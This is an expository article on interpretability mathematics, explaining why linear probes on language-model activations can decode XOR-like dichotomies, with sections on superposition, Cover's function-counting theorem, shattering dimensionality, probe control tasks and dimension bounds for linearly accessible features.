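# Superposition and the linear decodability of arbitrary dichotomies

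## Background: linear probes, dichotomies and superposition

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out what a simple readout can recover from it. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, and they have become a standard tool for studying what networks encode. They can also succeed on labels that have no evident role in the network's task. One proposed explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.

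The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes an experiment in which the language model LLaMA-2-13B was given short statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contained the word "not". A linear probe on the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". A language model plausibly keeps track of each property separately, but this combination of them has no obvious use in predicting the next word.

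### Features, probes and dichotomies

An activation vector is the list of d numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input. In the Alice experiment, d was 5,120. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "begins with Alice". In the simplest case, it is either present (1) or absent (0). Each feature has a feature vector, the direction in activation space that the network adds when the feature is present.

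The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point for most work on the subject. If any function of the input counts, then "exactly one of Alice and not" is a feature, and its presence in the activations needs no special explanation. They preferred to reserve the word for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a single unit) of its own. This definition allows a distinction between basic properties and mixtures of them, and the puzzle depends on that distinction.

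A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. It computes the dot product w·x with the activation vector x and outputs yes if the result exceeds the threshold. Researchers fit w to activation vectors with known labels, often by logistic regression. The vector w is the probe's readout direction, and it need not match any feature vector. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to the activations and another adds (0.6, 0.8). A readout along (1, 0) gives 1 for the first feature, but also 0.6 for the second. A readout along (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for the first feature and gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second.

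An accurate probe shows that a linear classifier can recover a label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that this does not show that the network uses the label; to show that, someone has to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour. Nor does a poor linear probe show that the information is missing. In the survey's smallest example, a single number carries two rare features, +1 for one and −1 for the other. A pair of thresholds recovers both features except when they occur together, but the best linear readout accounts for only half the variance of each, however rare they are.

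A dichotomy divides a set of inputs into two classes. Two features have four combinations of values, called conditions, and the experimenter presents each condition many times with different cities. The conjunction (AND) is true when both features are present, and the exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one is.

| Begins with "Alice" | Contains "not" | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
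| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four conditions allow 2⁴ = 16 dichotomies, including AND and XOR. The city statements also differ in whether they are true, which makes eight conditions and 256 dichotomies. Every added condition doubles the number of dichotomies. A network could hardly have a dedicated direction for every dichotomy of the features it encodes, so if probes succeed on most of the dichotomies people test, the explanation must require fewer dedicated directions.

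XOR is the standard test because a linear probe cannot read it from a sum of two feature vectors. If the network adds one vector for "Alice" and another for "not", the four conditions sit at the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate the corner where both features are present from the other three, so a probe can read AND. XOR puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line separates the two classes. A probe can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, for instance by answering yes whenever at least one feature is present, so the baseline is 75% accuracy when the conditions are equally common. A probe can do better only if the activations contain an interaction term, which is the part of the response to both features together that is not the sum of the responses to each.

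### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues began from a nuisance. Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated properties. Their explanation was that networks encode more features than they have neurons. They wrote the activation vector as a weighted sum,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its feature vector. Superposition is the case in which n, the number of features, is larger than d. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal, so some of the feature vectors must then overlap. The overlap of two unit vectors is their inner product: 0 at a right angle, 1 if they coincide. Mixed neurons alone do not establish superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, a rotation of two perfectly orthogonal feature vectors by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although nothing overlaps.

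Overlap matters at the moment of reading. For a readout direction wᵢ aimed at feature i, the sum above splits into two parts:

wᵢ·x = (wᵢ·vᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·vⱼ)fⱼ, with the sum running over all j other than i.

The first part is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features. A tilted readout direction, like (1, −0.75) above, can cancel some of this interference but not all. In d dimensions, a nonzero vector can be orthogonal to at most d − 1 linearly independent vectors. Suppose 10,000 feature vectors lie in 1,000 dimensions and any 1,000 of them are linearly independent, as is practically certain for random directions. Then a readout direction can be orthogonal to at most 999 of them, so at least 9,000 features besides its own will affect the readout whenever they are active.

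Elhage and colleagues studied why training would lead to such an arrangement, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a final ReLU that replaced negative values with zero. When the features were usually present, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

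The pentagon shows how features interfere and how sparsity limits the interference. If the five vectors have length 1 and a single feature is active, readouts along the vectors give 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s but also reduces the true signal to 0.69. This scheme can fail when two features are active. If they are not neighbours, each of them reads 0.19 before the offset, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. But if each feature is independently present in one input out of ten, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs, and a network can tolerate that error to represent three extra features.

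Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane, and for any fixed small limit on overlap, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains why. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/d, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d. For d = 1,000 this is 0.03, an angle within two degrees of perpendicular, and an overlap above 0.2 has a probability of less than two in a million. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distribution of all the pairwise angles, which makes precise the folklore that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly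 orthogonal.

Random directions also have close to the smallest overlaps that any arrangement can achieve. Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the sum of the squared overlaps between n unit vectors in d dimensions. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must therefore be at least 0.030, and for random vectors it is 0.032.

Small overlaps still accumulate. If k other features are active with equal strength and random directions, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √(k/d). For d = 1,000 and ten active features this is 0.1, which is easy to tell from a signal of 1. With a thousand active features it is as large as the signal. Interference therefore depends on how many features are active at once, and the total number of features can be enormous. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly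 and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), which is fewer than one in 100,000. However, the researchers chose the dictionary's size, and roughly 65% of its entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so 34 million is not a count of the model's features.

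Superposition has been demonstrated in toy networks, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that for large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". As evidence for it, they cite the dictionaries, whose entries are often easier to interpret than neurons and sometimes influence behaviour when researchers manipulate them. But they note that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with room for every feature. The model of one direction per feature also has exceptions. For example, some language models encode the days of the week as a circle in a plane. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has taken a trained layer, fixed a list of features and a standard of accuracy, and shown that more of those features are recoverable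 than the layer has dimensions. They list as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or merely a useful one.

### The proposed explanation and its rivals

The explanation of the Alice puzzle by superposition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A network encodes many sparse features, more than it has dimensions, along nearly orthogonal directions.

2. Every linear readout of such a layer therefore contains interference from other active features.

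3. This interference carries information about which combinations of features are present.

Conclusion: a linear probe can find almost any combination of features, including combinations that the network never uses.

A version of this argument appeared in the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. One commenter suggested that the model computes each of the two features slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, rather than computing the XOR separately. Even a slight difference is enough for a probe if it is systematic. The commenter's example was attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. If one head helps to bring in both features, its limited attention is divided between them, so it contributes less to "Alice" when it is also carrying "not". If so, only a small gap should separate the XOR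 classes, and XORs should become easier to read when a network has to learn more features in the same space. The commenter also proposed a cleaner test, which is to build by hand a network that computes features in superposition, without trying to make it compute XORs, and then probe it for them.

"Interference" has a wider meaning in that comment than in the sum above. In the sum, every feature vector is fixed, and interference arises only when something reads the result. In the comment, the vector that the network adds for "Alice" changes a little when "not" is present, so the change is by definition an interaction term. "Interference" could have either meaning in the third premise, and how much the premise can support depends on which meaning is used.

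Several other accounts compete with this one or overlap with it:

- The counting account starts from the size of the space. The city data supplied about 2,400 training statements for a probe with 5,120 weights, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labelling of those examples, whatever the network encodes.

- According to the random-feature account, a nonlinear layer with random, untrained weights already mixes its inputs so thoroughly that many combinations become linearly readable.

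- The kernel account describes such a layer by a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs after the nonlinear transformation, and derives from it which combinations are easy to read and which are hard.

- Neuroscientists have an account of their own in mixed selectivity: neurons that respond nonlinearly to combinations of task variables spread the conditions over more dimensions, and linear classification becomes easier.

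- On the aggregation account, the network computes many other features for good reasons, some of these happen to correlate with the combination, and the probe adds up their weak signals.

- The utility account holds that training favours such combinations because later layers can use them. "Not", for instance, reverses the meaning of what it applies to, and a reversal is an XOR.

Rohin Shah, a researcher who took part in the forum discussion, sorted the candidate explanations into two groups, incidental and utility. In incidental explanations, such as the argument from superposition, the XOR is a by-product of something else. Shah expected both kinds to be true to some extent, with utility explanations accounting for the combinations that a network encodes strongly and incidental explanations for the rest.

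## Labelling a finite set of points

The conclusion that a linear probe can find almost any combination of features conflates two claims. The first is that, however a fixed list of inputs is divided into two classes, a linear probe can separate them. The second is that, for every Boolean function of some features, there is a linear probe that gives the right answer on all inputs, including inputs not used to train it. A Boolean function of features is any rule that turns their values, each 0 or 1, into a yes or a no.

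A linear probe can often fit any labelling of a finite list of inputs, but this requires very little of the network. Someone could label 100 sentences by coin toss, train a probe on the labels and get all 100 right. The probe would amount to a lookup table for those sentences, and its success would be no evidence that the network combines features. This claim about lists is most similar to the claim about Boolean functions of features when the list has exactly one input for each combination of feature values, because a labelling of the list is then also a Boolean function.

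### Counting the separable labellings

If the points on the list are not specially aligned, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can separate depends only on how many points and how many dimensions there are. This result carries the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already given a proof and traced the method back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. For P points in N dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

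C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Most probes also have a threshold, which works like a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. For a probe with a threshold, the count is therefore C(P, N+1).

The exact condition behind "not specially aligned" is called general position. For a boundary through the origin, any N of the points must be linearly independent. With a threshold, no N+1 of them may lie in one hyperplane, so in the plane no three may lie on a line. The condition is mild, since random points from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one (Prüser, Kondor and Engel, 2021, *Aspects of a Phase Transition in High-Dimensional Random Geometry*). Points that violate it have fewer separable labellings than the same number of points in general position.

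The four corners of a square are in general position, so by the formula, a linear classifier with a threshold can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of their 16 possible labellings. The other two are XOR and its reverse.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first P points and add another point. If some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift either way puts that point in either class, so the old labelling extends in two ways. If no separating hyperplane passes through it, the new point has only one possible label. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is C(P, N−1). This gives

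C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1),

and repeated use of this rule produces the formula.

On the square, the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have eight labellings, all linearly separable. For six of them, a separating line can pass through the fourth corner, (1, 1), so (1, 1) can take either label. The other two give (0, 0) the opposite label from both of its neighbours. Seen from (1, 1), the corner (0, 0) lies between those neighbours, so no line through (1, 1) can separate it from both. In these two cases (1, 1) must take the same label as the neighbours, which excludes XOR and its reverse. The total is 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings.

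By the formula, the fraction of labellings that are separable equals the probability that P−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N−1 heads. If P is no larger than N, there are too few tosses to exceed N−1 heads, so every labelling is separable. If P = 2N, exactly half are. Adding a threshold raises these two values of P to N+1 and 2(N+1). In high dimensions, the fraction falls sharply around P = 2N. With 1,000 weights, about 99% of labellings are separable for 1,900 points, but only about 1.5% for 2,100. Cover described this as a capacity of two patterns per weight. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* treats this count as a null model, the result to expect when neither the points nor the labels have any structure.

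The count also limits the claim about features. A probe on the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,121 weights including its threshold, so the halfway mark is 10,242 points. Thirteen binary features have 8,192 combinations, which is below that mark. Fourteen have 16,384, and almost none of the possible Boolean functions of fourteen features are linearly readable. This holds however the network encodes the features, since no arrangement of points has more linearly separable dichotomies than general position. "Arbitrary dichotomies" can therefore only mean dichotomies of a modest number of conditions.

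### Eight conditions and shattering dimensionality

Conditions built from features are usually far from general position. In the Alice experiment, if the network adds one vector each for "Alice", "not" and truth, the eight conditions sit at the corners of a box. The box may be skewed, but a linear change of coordinates turns it into a cube without changing which labellings are separable. Eight points in general position in three dimensions would have 128 separable labellings out of 256. The corners of a cube have only 104, because many sets of four corners, such as those of a face, share a plane.

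Neuroscientists summarise such arrangements by their shattering dimensionality. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), a study of recordings from monkeys, defines this as the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all balanced dichotomies of the conditions. A balanced dichotomy puts half of the conditions in each class. Eight conditions have (8 choose 4)/2 = 35 balanced dichotomies, with the division by two because swapping the class names gives the same dichotomy. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 35 for visual stimuli that vary in colour, shape and width.

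On an exact cube, only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies are separable. To see why, write each variable as −1 or +1, so that the centre of the cube is the origin and every corner x has an opposite corner −x. Suppose the plane w·x = t separates a balanced dichotomy. We can assume t ≥ 0, since otherwise we could reverse w and swap the classes. If w·x > t at one corner, then w·x is negative at the opposite corner, which therefore lies on the other side of the plane. So the side with w·x > t has at most one corner from each of the cube's four opposite pairs. Because the dichotomy is balanced, that side has four corners, which means exactly one from each pair. Opposite corners therefore have opposite labels in any separable balanced dichotomy.

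Picking one corner from each of four pairs gives 2⁴ = 16 labellings, or eight dichotomies:

- Three are the single variables, such as "begins with Alice".

- Four are majority votes: "at least two of the three properties are present", or the same rule with one of the properties reversed. A plane separates each of these.

- One is the three-way XOR, which is true when an odd number of properties are present. No plane separates it. The average of its four "true" corners is the centre of the cube, and so is the average of its four "false" corners, whereas a separating plane would have to keep the two averages apart.

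The other 27 dichotomies, including the XOR of any two variables, give some pair of opposite corners the same label and so fail.

The cube's shattering dimensionality can look high even though four fifths of the dichotomies are inseparable. The best linear rule gets all eight corners right on seven dichotomies, seven corners right on 24, and six right on the remaining four, which are the three two-way XORs and the three-way XOR. The average accuracy is 31/35, or 0.89. A cube is therefore a more informative baseline than the chance level of 0.5. Bernardi and colleagues made this kind of comparison by simulating noisy boxes. They also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Its last hidden layer had a shattering dimensionality of 0.96, higher than any cube with equal noise at every corner could reach.

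A network can overcome the cube's limits by adding directions. A linear probe can separate eight points in every possible way if they span seven dimensions, but a cube spans only three. An interaction term for each of the three pairs of variables and one for all three together would supply the other four, if each term had its own direction. These terms could be arbitrarily small without noise, but with noise their size limits the probe's accuracy.

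### What near-orthogonality contributes

Near-orthogonality is the property that superposition is supposed to provide, and it does make arbitrary labellings easy to read. Suppose P items have activation vectors x₁ to x_P of length 1, pointing in random directions in d dimensions, and each item has an arbitrary label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A very simple readout is the sum of label times vector:

w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_P x_P.

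When the two classes are equally large, this direction is the difference between the class averages. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, use the same rule as an idealized model of a downstream neuron that learns from labelled examples. Applied to one of its own items, the readout gives

w·xᵢ = yᵢ + Σ yⱼ(xⱼ·xᵢ), with the sum running over all j other than i.

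The first term is the correct label, a signal of size 1. The rest is noise, the sum of P−1 small overlaps with random signs. Each overlap is typically about 1/√d, so the sum is about √((P−1)/d). This resembles the interference between k active features, √(k/d), but here only one item is present at a time, and the noise comes from the other items stored in the readout direction.

For 100 items in 1,000 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31. A label comes out wrong only if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which is more than three standard deviations and happens less than 0.1% of the time. The sum therefore usually gets all 100 arbitrary labels right, with no fitting beyond addition. Errors are even rarer in larger layers. According to *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), 99.9% of random pairs of vectors overlap by less than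 0.036 in roughly 8,000 dimensions, the size of the activation vectors in the language model Llama 3.1 70B. With 100 random items in that many dimensions, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.11.

If the P vectors are linearly independent, a linear readout can separate them under any labelling, even if they all point in nearly the same direction, because the P equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ always have a solution. With 1,000 random items in 1,000 dimensions, the simple sum misclassifies 16% of the items, while a probe that solves the equations misclassifies none. Near-orthogonality makes a readout easy to find and gives it a comfortable margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. For exactly orthogonal items, w has length √P and w·xᵢ is +1 or −1 for every item, so the margin is 1/√P, the largest possible for a readout through the origin. For 100 items the margin is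 0.1, and nearly orthogonal items come close to it.

Activation vectors of real inputs are harder to separate, because the inputs have much in common. Suppose each of 100 sentences activates 100 equally strong, orthogonal features, 99 of which are shared by all the sentences. The shared features don't help tell the sentences apart. The one feature unique to each sentence has only a tenth of the vector's length, so the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Every labelling is still separable, but the boundary passes very close to all the points.

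Fewer labellings of the cube's corners are linearly decodable, because no corner has a feature of its own. Four of the eight corners share each feature, so the points span only three dimensions even if the layer has thousands.

In these examples, the labellings are separable because each item has its own feature and there are fewer items than dimensions, not because there are more features than dimensions. One hundred items with one private feature each fit into 1,000 dimensions without superposition, and all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings are separable. If 10,000 items each have a private feature in the same space, the features are in superposition but still nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of only 0.03. The noise in the summed readout is then 3.2, which gives an error rate of 38%. Because the number of items now exceeds 2(d+1), practically none of the possible labellings is separable by any readout,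 by Cover's count.

More generally, packing features into fewer dimensions can remove separable labellings but cannot create any. If the activation vector x is a sum of fixed feature vectors vᵢ, each weighted by its feature's value, then w·x is a weighted sum of the feature values, with weight w·vᵢ on feature i. Any labelling that a probe can separate in the compressed activations is therefore also separable in the full list of n feature values.

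### Training points, new presentations and new items

A probe's accuracy has a different meaning depending on which data the researcher uses to measure it. Three kinds of test are easy to confuse:

1. Training points: the probe classifies the activation vectors that it has already seen with their labels.

2. New presentations: the items are the same, but the activation vectors are new, as when a word occurs in another sentence.

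3. New items: the probe classifies items that were absent from its training data.

A probe's success on its training points is almost worthless as evidence when there are fewer points than weights. A probe can fit any labels even to noisy activation vectors recorded in 1,000 dimensions from 100 identical inputs, one vector per input, because the noise alone puts the vectors in general position. The Alice experiment had far fewer points than weights.

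Testing a probe on new presentations of the same items can reveal that it has fitted noise, because the noise is different each time. A probe for arbitrary labels can still pass this test if the items differ enough. For example, if 100 orthogonal items in 1,000 dimensions have noise added that is as long as the item vectors and spread evenly over all directions, only about 0.03 of the noise's length falls along any one readout direction. The best readout then misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of new presentations when the margin is 0.1, but 38% when the margin is 0.01, as it was when the sentences shared 99 of 100 features.

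When items vary widely in a few directions, rather than slightly in all of them, fewer dimensions are left for the readout. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends Cover's count to this case. If each of P items can vary without limit in D directions of its own, the readout must be orthogonal to all PD directions, and the number of separable labellings falls to C(P, N − PD). In 1,000 dimensions, half of all labellings are separable for 2,000 fixed points. If each item varies without limit in nine directions, that number drops to about 105 items. For less extreme variation, it lies between 105 and 2,000.

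In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) deliberately ran the test with arbitrary labels. They gave each distinct word in a corpus one of 45 labels at random, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. On new sentences, a linear probe recovered 71.2% of the random labels, while one trained on the words' real parts of speech reached 97.2%. Restricting the probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy to 64.0% on the random labels but only to 97.0% on parts of speech. Real parts of speech group similar words together, so a probe needs far fewer independent directions to read them than to memorize a random label for each word.

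Hewitt and Liang designed these control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize by itself, but accuracy on them also depends on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on randomly assigned word labels dropped substantially when an untrained language model replaced the trained one. This fits the calculation with private features, where a probe can memorize labels for words only as well as the activations distinguish the words.

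A probe cannot generalise arbitrary labels to new items. If each word's label is decided by a coin flip, the labels of the training words contain no information about the label of a new one. Hewitt and Liang therefore put the maximum accuracy on their random labels at the share of test words that had occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Chance accuracy can still be high. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found probes that placed the right colour of an object among their top ten answers more than 82% of the time by exploiting how common each label was. Six such cases were identified with a control task.

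Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in different classes. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. In high dimensions, nearly all new points remain ambiguous until there are two training points per dimension. Beyond that, the probability of ambiguity falls slowly, to one half at three training points per dimension and one tenth at eleven. So in the range where a probe can fit most arbitrary labellings, fitting the training labels leaves the class of almost any new item undetermined.

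Cover's calculation doesn't account for the fact that real categories tend to cluster, or that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both help when the labels follow something in the activations. In the error formula of Wakhloo and colleagues, the number of training examples p appears only in the product pc², where c measures the correlation between the activations and the variables behind the labels. More examples therefore reduce the error when c is well above zero, but when c is zero the error is one half regardless of p.

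Which test a probe has passed also depends on what counts as an item. If each statement in the Alice experiment is an item, a probe that finds the XOR in statements about cities it has never seen has passed the test on new items, and memorized statements cannot explain its success. If each combination of "Alice", "not" and truth is an item, a statement about another city is only a new presentation of one of eight conditions, and the probe could still be a lookup table with eight entries. Such a table works only if the average activations of the conditions deviate from the corners of a box by enough to stand out from the variation between cities.

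## What linear interference cannot decode

The third premise of the argument from superposition is that interference carries information about which combinations of features are present. But when the activation vector is a sum of fixed feature vectors scaled by the feature values, a linear probe can decode only what some weighted sum of those values separates. No weighted sum separates the exclusive-or of two features, so a linear probe cannot decode it.

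### The ceiling on XOR

Take two features A and B with feature vectors a and b, and suppose that all other features are independent of both. Let x₀₀ be the average activation vector when neither A nor B is present, x₁₀ the average when only A is present, and so on. The other features contribute the same average vector m in all four conditions, so

x₀₀ = m, x₁₀ = m + a, x₀₁ = m + b, x₁₁ = m + a + b,

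and therefore x₀₀ + x₁₁ = x₁₀ + x₀₁.

Suppose that a probe separated the XOR classes, with w·x above a threshold t when exactly one feature is present and at most t otherwise. Adding the inequalities within each class shows that w·(x₁₀ + x₀₁) would be greater than 2t and w·(x₀₀ + x₁₁) would be at most 2t. But the two sums are the same vector, so no such probe exists. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the classical version of this proof, for two bare inputs, and traces it to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 critique of single-layer networks. The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions, the number of other features or the angle between a and b, so it holds with or without superposition.

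A linear probe could still be right most of the time, but its accuracy is at most 75% if the four combinations of A and B are equally common and independent of the other features. When the other features are fixed, they shift the readout by a constant, which leaves the four combinations at the corners of a parallelogram, and a linear probe classifies at most three of them correctly. Because the four combinations are equally likely under every setting of the other features, the 75% limit holds for each setting and therefore overall.

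A linear probe's maximum accuracy on XOR is higher when the four combinations of A and B are not equally common, because the best linear rule misclassifies only the rarest one. If A and B each appear independently in 10% of inputs, they occur together in only 1%, and a probe for "A or B" has 99% accuracy on XOR. Raw accuracy is therefore misleading when features are sparse, and a fair test of XOR needs all four combinations in equal numbers.

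The third premise is true in a weaker sense. Suppose again that A adds (1, 0) to the activations and B adds (0.6, 0.8). A readout along (1, 0) gives 0 when neither feature is present, 1 for A alone, 0.6 for B alone and 1.6 for both. The XOR is true exactly when the result lies between, say, 0.3 and 1.3, so this single number determines the XOR. But extracting it takes two thresholds, and a linear probe has only one. The information also doesn't come from interference, because if the two feature vectors were orthogonal, a readout along their sum would give 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the XOR would again be true only in the middle of the range.

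### Conjunctions, and the cost of interference

The identity also limits how closely a weighted sum can match other functions of A and B. Let y₀₀, y₁₀, y₀₁ and y₁₁ be the values that a readout should return, and let

I = y₀₀ + y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁.

For a Boolean function f of two features A and B, the interaction term is I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). The same expression is zero for any weighted sum of A and B plus a constant, so a linear readout's absolute errors on the four inputs must add up to at least |I|, and the largest must be at least |I|/4. I is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, so the largest error is at least 1/4 for both. The readout (A + B)/2 − 1/4 achieves this for AND, with the values −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, and a threshold at 1/2 then classifies every case correctly. For XOR, I is −2, so the largest error is at least 1/2. The only readout that achieves this returns 1/2 for every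 input, so it carries no information about the features.

A linear probe can therefore read AND and OR without superposition, and interference only adds errors. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with random feature vectors of length 1. The natural readout direction for AND is a + b. Before interference, this readout is about 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are, so the threshold is 1.5. If 50 other features are active, each adds its overlaps with a and b, and the total noise is typically √(2 × 50/1,000), or about 0.32. When one or both of the features are present, the signal is only 0.5 from the threshold, and the noise pushes it across about 6% of the time. When neither is present, errors are extremely rare. For OR, the threshold is 0.5, so the error rate is about 6% when neither or only one feature is present, and errors are extremely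 rare when both are. A readout of A alone has noise of 0.22 and an error rate of 1.3%.

A better choice of readout direction does not help much here. Shi and colleagues compare the best linear readout with a readout along the feature vectors themselves, for features that are uncorrelated and equally variable and whose vectors spread evenly over the space. The best readout has a squared error n/d times smaller, a factor of ten in this example, but only because it multiplies each feature vector by d/n, which shrinks every estimate towards zero. A probe with an adjustable threshold gains nothing from this, because the signal and the noise shrink by the same factor.

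AND is also readable only if the readouts of A and B have nearly constant values. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "linearly represented". In the weak sense, a hyperplane separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. In the strong sense, called ε-linear, a readout is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. If A and B are both ε-linearly represented, the sum of their readouts is within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2, so a probe can separate AND whenever ε is below 1/4.

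The weak sense guarantees much less. Suppose two activations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each feature is present when its activation exceeds 1/2. A probe can read either feature perfectly. But their conjunction occupies one quarter of a square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest. The best diagonal line, x₁ + x₂ = 4/3, misclassifies one point in twelve. Hänni and colleagues prove that when features are only weakly represented, their AND and OR may remain inseparable even after another layer of neurons.

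### How many features a linear readout can recover

An error rate of about 1% is tolerable for one probe but not for a layer that has to read thousands of features at once. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, 50 of them active, an error rate of 1.3% means that about 126 inactive features read as active on a typical input, more than twice the number that are active. Several papers from 2026 work out how many dimensions are enough to prevent this.

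Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a fixed linear readout also recovers each feature's value to within ε. The readouts must work for every set of at most k active features out of n. Older results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a nonlinear decoder can recover the features from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log n is enough, and that the number required grows almost quadratically with k.

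The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses near-orthogonality. If every pair of feature vectors overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features can contribute at most ε to any other feature's readout, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition once d is large enough. With the constants in the proof, a million features with ten active at once need about 26,000 dimensions to keep the readouts within 1/2 of their correct values, allowing a 1% chance that the random directions are unsuitable. With 20 active at once, they need about 103,000.

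The lower bound is harder to prove, because a readout direction can differ from its feature vector. Garg and colleagues put all the overlaps between readout directions and feature vectors into an n × n table. These vectors have d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair whose overlap is greater than ε/k in magnitude. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some readout has overlaps of this size with at least 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and when those k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than the permitted error ε.

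The bound also holds when each feature is either present or absent and has its own threshold. It still holds if each readout has an offset and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. The set of active features is fixed before the feature vectors are drawn at random, and the readouts have to succeed only with high probability. Interference from different features then mostly cancels, and the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to k instead of k². Without other noise, Vompa's condition is

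d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability that any readout fails. For a million features with ten active, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this is about 1,500 dimensions, and for 20 active features about 3,100.

| What has to succeed | Dimensions needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| A nonlinear decoder, for every set of k active features | k log(n/k) is enough |
| Fixed linear readouts, for every set of k active features | k² log n is enough; at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
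| Fixed linear readouts, with high probability for a given set | k log n is enough |

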